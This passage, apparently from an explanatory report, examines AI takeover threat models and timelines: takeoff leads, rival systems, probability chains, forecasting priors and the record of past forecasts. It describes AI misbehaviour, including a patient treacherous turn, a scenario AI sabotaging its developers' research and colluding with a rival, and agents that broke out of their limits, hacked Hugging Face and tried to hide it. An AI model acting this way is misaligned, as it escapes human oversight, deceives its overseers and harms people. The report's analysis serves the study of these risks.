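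These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a moderate takeoff, the leader may or may not get far enough ahead to form a singleton, and that depends as much on when progress speeds up as on how long the takeoff lasts. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which the leader starts six months ahead, takes nine months to reach the crossover, and then needs only three more to reach superintelligence. At that point the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. The leader could use those three months to disable the other project and make its own position permanent.

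If the lead is only two months, the follower has already passed the crossover when the leader finishes, and is two months from finishing too. The outcome then depends on what a superintelligence can do to a strong rival in two months. In this example, the leader needs a three-month lead to finish before the follower begins to accelerate. More generally, the lead needed equals the time from the crossover to the finish, so smaller leads become dangerous if that time is shorter.

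Even a fairly gradual transition might produce one dominant project. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a slogan Kokotajlo had heard from Paul Christiano. He put the chance that a single project could pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more, whether or not it chose to use that advantage. Many people had taken the slogan to mean that no project could. Kokotajlo argued by analogy with history, so his figure is a considered guess.

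Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an intelligence explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, because everything it needs is inside a few data centres. They expect an explosion that also depended on better chips and more factories to spread power across many countries and industries. This second kind might start more slowly, although they think it could eventually become very fast.

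A lead can also shrink. Rivals copy ideas, hire away staff and steal designs, and knowing that something works helps them to build it. Bostrom thought an AI might be better than a human organisation at protecting its lead, because it would have no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets. That would apply only once machines did most of the work, and until then an AI company is as prone to leaks as any other company.

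Not everyone with a decisive advantage uses it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike while the monopoly lasted, and the US government proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. Neither plan produced a singleton. An advantage can therefore expire before its owner acts on it, but in this case the owner was an elected government with reasons for restraint that a machine might not share.

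### Could rival systems hold one another in check?

AI 2027 has a single leading American company, partly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that he now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have foreseen this, since no single company ended up with most of the computing power. Google DeepMind's recovery in the autumn of 2026 also suggests a close race.

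If several AI systems had similar abilities, each company or government would have one that could watch for trouble from the others. A system that tried to seize control might face opponents as capable as itself. Chan and colleagues note that advances could also help defenders more than attackers in some fields. Wide access to new technology would keep any one state from gaining a large lead.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, also raised an argument from self-interest, which he attributed to an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. If many AIs with different aims have to trade with one another, they will want secure property. An AI that helped dispossess humans because they were obsolete would set a precedent for its own treatment when a better AI came along, so it would do better to respect everyone's property, including ours. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, and that AIs near the limit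 would no longer need to fear being overtaken and would lose this reason to protect the weak. Filan replied that reaching the limit might take a very long time, and they disagree largely about how long.

The argument for checks and balances is weaker if rival AIs can make deals. In AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese systems negotiate a settlement and jointly design a successor that serves both their aims. Both governments believe it will keep the peace. In the version that ends badly, neither system is pursuing its makers' interests, and the two divide the future between themselves. As soon as they agree, the two rivals become a single decision-making agency with nobody above it.

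Close races can also become lopsided. Lifland suggested that the company with the best AI would get more value from each chip than its competitors and might buy their chips. A government might come to rely on one company's system, giving it an advantage that its abilities alone wouldn't. A two-month lead that would matter little in an ordinary software market can be large during a fast takeoff.

Lifland expected that if many people had their own superintelligence, the world would need much stronger global governance, because some technologies may be too destructive to leave unregulated. A body strong enough to enforce such rules on everyone could itself be a singleton, perhaps a benign one with humans in charge.

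### Would it strike at once or wait?

An AI planning a treacherous turn might keep waiting even after it could win. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy argues that a machine with hostile aims and no natural lifespan might spend years or decades gathering resources and trust. Meanwhile, people would give it control of their power grids, finance, health care and security because it ran them well. By the time it acted openly, they would be unable to resist it or even manage without it.

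An AI with competitors can't safely wait for decades, because another company may build a stronger one, or the AI's own developers may retrain or replace it. An AI that has no rival and that nobody can switch off risks very little by waiting. Yampolskiy's argument for patience is therefore much more convincing for an AI without rivals than for one that is still competing, unless the competing AI can pass its aims on to its successors.

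The AI in AI 2027 behaves this way. It sabotages its company's research so that the next model will serve its aims, and it stays inside the company, where the chips are. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped AI might get caught and would have far less computing power than the systems it left behind, while an AI that stayed could end up advising the company and then the government. An AI has the most reason to escape if it expects to be replaced and can't influence what replaces it.

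In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the team put the point of no return at about the same time. The AI takes over openly in 2030. In the two years between, it builds robots, factories and power stations until it can survive without people, while officials still sign documents. Lifland said the team hadn't thought hard about the exact interval, but he saw little reason for the AI to hurry, because the main risk of waiting was that humans would take back control, and the AI would know this was very unlikely.

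Real systems have so far acted sooner. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. Instead, the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is evidence that AI agents will coordinate, exceed their limits and try to hide it, but not that these agents had a long-term plan.

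An AI takeover therefore has at least two dates: when people lose the ability to stop the system, and when they find out that they have lost it.

| Course of events | When people could no longer stop it | When they would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fast seizure | Hours or days after the system becomes strong enough | At about the same time |
| AI 2027 | About the end of 2027 | 2030 |
| Yampolskiy's patient AI | At some point during years of growing dependence | Possibly decades later |

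The dates Zweibelson gave in 2023 for a singleton moving against its makers could be right about the visible attack and still be useless as a warning. An armed force that waited for the attack would be preparing after the outcome was already decided. Under Yampolskiy's assumptions, control may pass gradually, as more and more jobs become impossible to do with the machine turned off.

### Multiplying the steps

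The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of each later step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a forecaster believes that:

- there is an 80 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2040;
- if it arrives, there is a 30 per cent chance that one system goes on to dominate;
- if one system dominates, there is a 40 per cent chance that it acts against its makers.

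The chance that a superintelligence built by 2040 eventually leads to a hostile singleton is then 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.096, or 9.6 per cent. The machine could wait until well after 2040 to take hostile action.

This forecaster's median date for superintelligence is certainly before 2040 and perhaps in the early 2030s. The forecaster also believes that the danger of a hostile singleton is real, but has no median date for it, meaning a year by which it is as likely as not. Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive eventually, the probability of a hostile singleton would be only 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 per cent.

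Leaving aside delays between the steps, the threat reaches even odds only when the chance of superintelligence reaches 0.5 divided by the product of the two later probabilities. The forecasters below all give superintelligence an 80 per cent chance by 2040:

| Illustrative forecaster | One system dominates | It acts against its makers | Total, from superintelligence by 2040 | Total, if superintelligence is certain eventually | Median date for a hostile singleton |
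|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 40% | 9.6% | 12% | None |
| Much more worried | 75% | 70% | 42% | 52.5% | When superintelligence is 95% likely |
| Sceptical | 5% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | None |

The worried forecaster has a median date for AI takeover, but it is very late because the probability of takeover reaches 50% only once superintelligence is almost certain to have arrived. The worried and sceptical forecasters agree completely on when superintelligence will come, but their total probabilities of takeover differ by a factor of about a hundred.

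Multiplying the average chance of each step can give the wrong total when the steps share a cause. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the chance of dominance is 50 per cent and the chance of a hostile act is 60 per cent, because developers have less time to find and fix bad goals. In a slow one, the chances are 10 and 20 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 40 per cent, as before, but the total is 12.8 per cent, a third higher than 9.6. It is higher because the 40 per cent is an average over all takeoffs, while most of the cases in which one system dominates are fast ones, where a hostile act is more likely.

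A forecaster who has no median date for the emergence of a hostile singleton can still say something about timing by estimating how likely one is ever to emerge and, if one does, when. For example, a forecaster who thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that one ever emerges, and whose median date if it does is 2036, would put the chance of one emerging by 2036 at 6 per cent.

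## Why do informed forecasters still disagree by decades or more?

The illustrative forecasters above agreed on when superintelligence would arrive and differed only over what would follow. Real forecasters also disagree about the arrival date, often by decades, even when they have seen the same data. The wording of survey questions explains part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from what people believed before they saw the evidence, and from disagreement over three questions about how AI develops and spreads.

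### What elapsed time alone implies

A "prior" is what someone believes before looking at the details of a case. One simple prior for AGI is based only on how long people have been trying to build it. AI research began in earnest at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed without AGI, at least by the stricter definitions.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for problems like this. His example was a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants the odds that it will rise tomorrow. To apply his "rule of succession" to AGI, a forecaster treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and begins by regarding every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *N* failures, the chance of another failure next year is (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2), which is now 71/72. The chance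 of failing in every one of the next *n* years is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × (70 + *n*)/(71 + *n*) = 71 ÷ (71 + *n*)

The chance that AGI has arrived reaches 10 per cent about 8 years after 2026 (around 2034), 50 per cent after 71 years (around 2097) and 90 per cent after 639 years (around 2665).

"Decades if not centuries" is a fair summary of that range, which is wide because the calculation uses so little information. Oddly, each year without AGI moves the median two years later, because the median is always about as far in the future as the starting point is in the past. Applied at the end of 2006, the rule would have given a median of 2057.

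### Counting effort instead of years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to the record up to the end of 2020 and got a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The same calculation at the end of 2026 gives 12 per cent, because it counts six more years without AGI and leaves six fewer before 2036. Davidson thought his result was much too high because Laplace's rule starts with a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which implies that the Dartmouth researchers had even odds of building AGI by 1957.

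Davidson replaced that starting chance with 1 in *X*. To choose *X*, he considered how often similar efforts succeed, such as attempts by a serious scientific field to build an ambitious but feasible technology. In its simplest form, his version gives:

chance of no AGI in the next *n* years = (*N* + *X* − 1) ÷ (*N* + *X* − 1 + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. Davidson favoured values from 100 to 1,000. Setting *X* to 300 cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. With the same value and the record up to 2026, the chance reaches 10 per cent in 2067 and 50 per cent in about 2395. Correcting the flaw in Laplace's rule therefore makes a forecast of centuries look moderate.

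Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because a year in which a few hundred people worked on AI counts the same as one in which hundreds of thousands did. Davidson tried counting each fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as one attempt. Both have grown quickly, so recent years contain many attempts. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. At a factor of four, compute doubles twice a year. If it doubled only every two years, the same growth would take four years.

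Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as an attempt | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting effort multiplies the central estimate by two to four, but the result is still below the 20 per cent that Davidson got from Laplace's rule. His weighted average of the different versions was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, allowing for some probability that AGI is impossible. He stressed that he chose the weights by intuition.

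He also concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent, a person would need to have believed *before* AI research started that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief needs some justification other than the 70 years of failure.

Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for people to update with other evidence. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and whether AGI existed yet. That person couldn't tell a year when the best programs played draughts from one when an AI led about a quarter of the research work at a leading AI company, as Anthropic estimates Claude did in August 2026. Anyone who knows about that progress should give it far more weight than the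 number of years that have passed without AGI.

Forecasters can disagree about how much likelier the results of 2026 are if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Suppose one person starts with Laplace's 12 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and another uses *X* = 300 and starts with 2.6 per cent. If both think the results are 50 times likelier, they move to 88 and 58 per cent. If both think the results are only five times likelier, they move to 41 and 12 per cent. Their priors still matter, but disagreeing about the strength of the evidence could move their forecasts even further apart.

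### Are current methods enough?

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions. They finished their review in early 2026, before most of the results that people now argue about. (AI models drafted most of the text, with the researchers directing and checking it.)

Forecasters disagree first about whether today's methods can reach general ability with more computing power and data. Those who think so rely on "scaling laws", the finding that a model's errors fall by a predictable fraction each time its developers double the compute or data. These laws have held across several orders of magnitude, and nobody has a principled reason to expect them to fail at a particular size. The same basic method has also produced competence in coding, mathematics and medicine at once. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose from about 8 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 per cent for Google's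 Gemini 3 Pro, and have since passed 40.

Critics reply that a model can keep getting better at predicting text without gaining the abilities it lacks. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, argues that language models have no internal model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no real ability to plan. He wants to replace them with systems that learn abstract representations from observation. Critics also worry about a coming shortage of human-written text for training, which one estimate puts between 2026 and 2032. In the strongest version of the critics' argument, current systems can't invent the better methods that would replace them, so progress has to wait for human insight.

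LeCun thinks the leading companies are taking the wrong approach, but in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later possibilities. A forecaster can therefore reject their approach and still expect AGI well before 2050.

Optimists think METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes this dispute less important. If AI is already speeding up AI research, it may help people find a missing method sooner. Critics can answer that improving the current kind of system faster is no evidence of an ability to invent another kind.

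Both sides can find support in how AI is now trained for specific jobs. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that builds practice workplaces, or environments, for AI. A data company picks one narrow job, such as arranging a cross-border leveraged buyout, and hires an expert to design the documents, the task and the marking scheme. AI developers buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them. A system that needs a separate environment for each job doesn't look very general. But AI agents now help build the environments. If they can do that cheaply enough, AI might cover most of the economy one job at a time and become superhuman at many jobs, while still failing at some tasks that people find easy.

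Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect test scores to keep rising, so the important measure is how well the resulting models handle problems unlike anything in their training. Nobody yet knows how to design a test that can tell real generalisation from very good pattern-matching.

### How fast does ability spread into use?

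Even if AGI existed, people would disagree about how quickly it would change an economy or a government. Those who expect fast change note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. They also think more capable systems, unlike earlier technologies, could work out for themselves how to fit into an organisation. Competition between companies and between countries would push everyone to adopt them.

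Others think the number of users is the wrong measure, because deep economic change depends on regulation, liability, retraining and physical equipment, and took decades with past technologies. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the great powers that could spread a technology throughout their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it.

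The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the word to reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species.

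Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, which the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the spread of AI into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around AI. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun. Factories were similarly slow to reorganise around electricity. Their owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them organise factories around the assembly line.

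His team also measured reliability separately from ability. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

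Software engineering is an early test because programmers adopted AI so quickly. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and the other work took as long as before, engineers would work at most one and a half times as fast. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures in September, Narayanan wrote that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

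Both sides can find support in the data. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Research on Danish workers found that AI had almost no effect on the wider labour market up to early 2024. But these results are old by the standards of AI, and METR's newer experiment found that switching from one 2026 model to another nearly doubled people's speed on one research task. One would also expect a lack of economy-wide gains at the start of a large change, since electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures.

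People who expect fast change can also point out that the most important adopters are the AI companies, which don't need to wait for hospitals or courts. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems.

This dispute matters less for the date of a takeover than for jobs. An AI could become far more capable inside a company while the outside economy barely changed, giving outsiders little warning. It could also break into computers it had not been given access to. Slow adoption would still make a takeover harder, because people would not yet have put AI in charge of much. Poor reliability would also make it harder. A plan with 20 steps, each 95 per cent likely to work, succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time if the failures are independent and the AI can't recover from any of them.

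### How sudden will the gains be?

The last disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level, and whether people will have time to respond. The takeoff models described above give very different answers depending on their inputs, and forecasters also bring different expectations to them.

Some forecasters expect a gradual rise, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then moderately, then greatly, with visible effects at each stage. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times today's rate. Some research supports the gradual view by suggesting that some apparent leaps in AI ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. When researchers gave models partial credit for answers close to the right one, those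 leaps turned into steady improvement.

Others expect the feedback loop to take hold inside a laboratory, before the public has used the systems involved. A third group expects bottlenecks to make the step to superintelligence take a decade or more, even after AI has automated all AI research.

Since November, people who expect rapid gains have been able to cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. A few days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, Cotra already thought it had. Sceptics question both the evidence and what people infer from it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, and points to Anthropic's share sale, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion.

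Narayanan argued in September that people were failing to distinguish between giving AI a task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and setting off an intelligence explosion. Individual scientists have become more productive for decades while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone gets similar ideas from similar models. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens one part of this argument. METR found faster progress and not just more automation, although only on well-specified tasks at one company. The assessment doesn't settle whether faster progress will lead to an intelligence explosion.

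In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan also distinguished self-improving AI from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none guarantees any other. "Self-improvement" might mean only that a program tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that work, which computer scientists have been automating for years, or it might mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects AI to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle where success is hard to define. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics since he spoke, which fits his expectation because a computer can check a proof.

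His main argument against a sudden superintelligence is that the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials for a new medicine can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Nobody, however intelligent, will forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast. He thinks many other tasks have similar limits. In tasks where there is room to improve, he expects people using AI tools to compete successfully with AI acting alone.

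These examples are more convincing about medicine than about conflict. A machine could take control without being able to cure cancer or predict next year's storms, and it could make many mistakes as long as its human opponents made more. People with good AI tools might well be able to resist it, but only if those tools stayed under their control.

Narayanan says the "normal technology" framework applies "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and names self-improvement as a possible cause. In his September note he wrote that people could keep control of increasingly capable AI if they stayed involved at enough points, but that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors unaided, could undermine that control. He thought governments should regulate such loops directly. He and the forecasters who expect trouble in 2027 therefore worry about much the same event, and differ mostly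 over how soon it could happen and how much it would change.

Sarma and colleagues combine the answers to the three questions into four typical positions:

| Position | Main belief | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current methods are enough, and AI will speed up its own development | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Current methods need some important additions | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
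| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Current methods will hit fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | AGI may come soon, but society will absorb it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

None of the four forecasts is for a date centuries away, although "2050s or later" does not rule one out. The economic sceptic's date is for a different event from the other three, so someone could hold that position and still expect AGI in 2028.

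### What happened when the two sides talked

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long discussion would bring forecasters closer together, as it should if they disagreed only because they hadn't properly heard one another's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

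The researchers recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. The worried participants were all specialists, recruited through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants also looked for questions whose answers would most change their minds about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Most of the questions had answers due by 2030.

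| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI that beats human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

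The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The worried group's median did fall, but several members said they had changed their minds because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

The last row is the closest any survey or forecast described here comes to dating an AI singleton. Participants estimated when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. That outcome didn't have to involve a single machine in charge, or a hostile one, and some participants might have welcomed it.

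The two groups' forecasts of when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart, though they agreed almost exactly about the arrival of powerful AI. The median sceptic gave powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, but expected humans to remain the main force for about 350 years after that. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The sceptics' argument for "centuries away" is more careful than anything in Zweibelson's 2023 articles, and it rests entirely on the steps after human-level AI. The exact years deserve little weight because each group had only eleven people, chosen because they disagreed.

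Very little that could happen by 2030 would bring the groups together. One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Each group also expected to learn a lot from finding out whether its own peers had changed their minds.

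The groups' specific arguments rested on different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and choosing between them is much like choosing Davidson's *X*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, similarly observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to their holders. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since a single product should hardly change anyone's view of where AI is going.

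The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. Incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are closer to that kind of evidence than anything available in 2023. Many sceptics were also concerned about the risk despite their low estimates. One thought a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

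## How well have past forecasts done?

The founders of AI research expected human-level machines far too early. In recent years, forecasters have mostly expected advances later than they came, at least for abilities that can be measured. The few forecasts of superintelligence whose dates have passed were made more than fifty years ago, and they were wrong.

### Too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

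I. J. Good, who coined the term "ultraintelligent machine", predicted when the intelligence explosion would happen. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his estimate moved 16 years later, and 2004, the last year in his final range, passed without such a machine.

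Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these predictions in context and found that some of the most famous examples of early hype are exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. But he also expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

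Military planners were already asking for dates then. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that a study group on the US Air Force's future research did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider thought this left about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

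Many researchers were more cautious. Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, which included a question about a machine takeover, also asked when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27 per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent chose more than 50. By most definitions, human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so about three in five had predicted it too early. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts even discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

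### Ten million years

Zweibelson gives an example of a forecast that put a technology's arrival too late. *The Singleton Paradox* says that in 1903, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* published an "informed, rational article" saying aeroplanes would take another 10 million years.

The editorial actually said "from one million to ten million years", and it was more of a joke than a forecast. It appeared on 9 October, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine had dropped into the Potomac River straight after launch. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, from an American association of aviation enthusiasts, quotes the reasoning. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years of evolution to fly easily, and one with no wings needed ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might need a million or more. The Wrights flew 69 days later.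 (The title counts from the lower end of the range.)

The editorial's dismissal of flying machines is evidence that outsiders can misjudge a field by its public failures. On the day it appeared, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that he and his brother had started assembling their aircraft. But one notorious mistake can't show how often such dismissals are wrong, because people forget the newspapers that correctly mocked machines that never flew.

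### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year the forecaster gave for a 50 per cent chance. He had to use his judgement for vague phrases such as "during this century".

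About a third of the predictions, 34 out of 95, put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering "weak evidence" that experts prefer this distance. One common explanation is that a date about twenty years off is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too late to embarrass them during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

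Researchers had expected experts to be bad at forecasting human-level AI, because people learn good judgement from quick feedback on whether they were right, which these forecasters don't get.

The study is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this came from a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording *how* each person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

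| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic group. Every group except the last favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though the numbers are small.

The sample is also skewed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala worked, noted that people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to publish a prediction. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. We can infer little about the other predictions from the 15 failures, because only predictions with dates before 2012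 could have failed by then.

The joke that AI is always equally far away doesn't describe current forecasts well either. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. In the 2023 survey, that fell to 24 years. Some forecasters who work from trends now expect AI to take over AI research within about a year.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

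In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

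Some of the forecasts he checked were his own, made on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
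| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two worst misses were on the tests of mathematics and programming, though he had been more optimistic about them than most of the panel. He says he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, and the faster one continued. He also says he hadn't appreciated that when progress is exponential, a score takes as long to rise from 10 to 20 per cent as from 2 to 4, whereas people who see a two-point rise tend to expect another two points.

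The largest error concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

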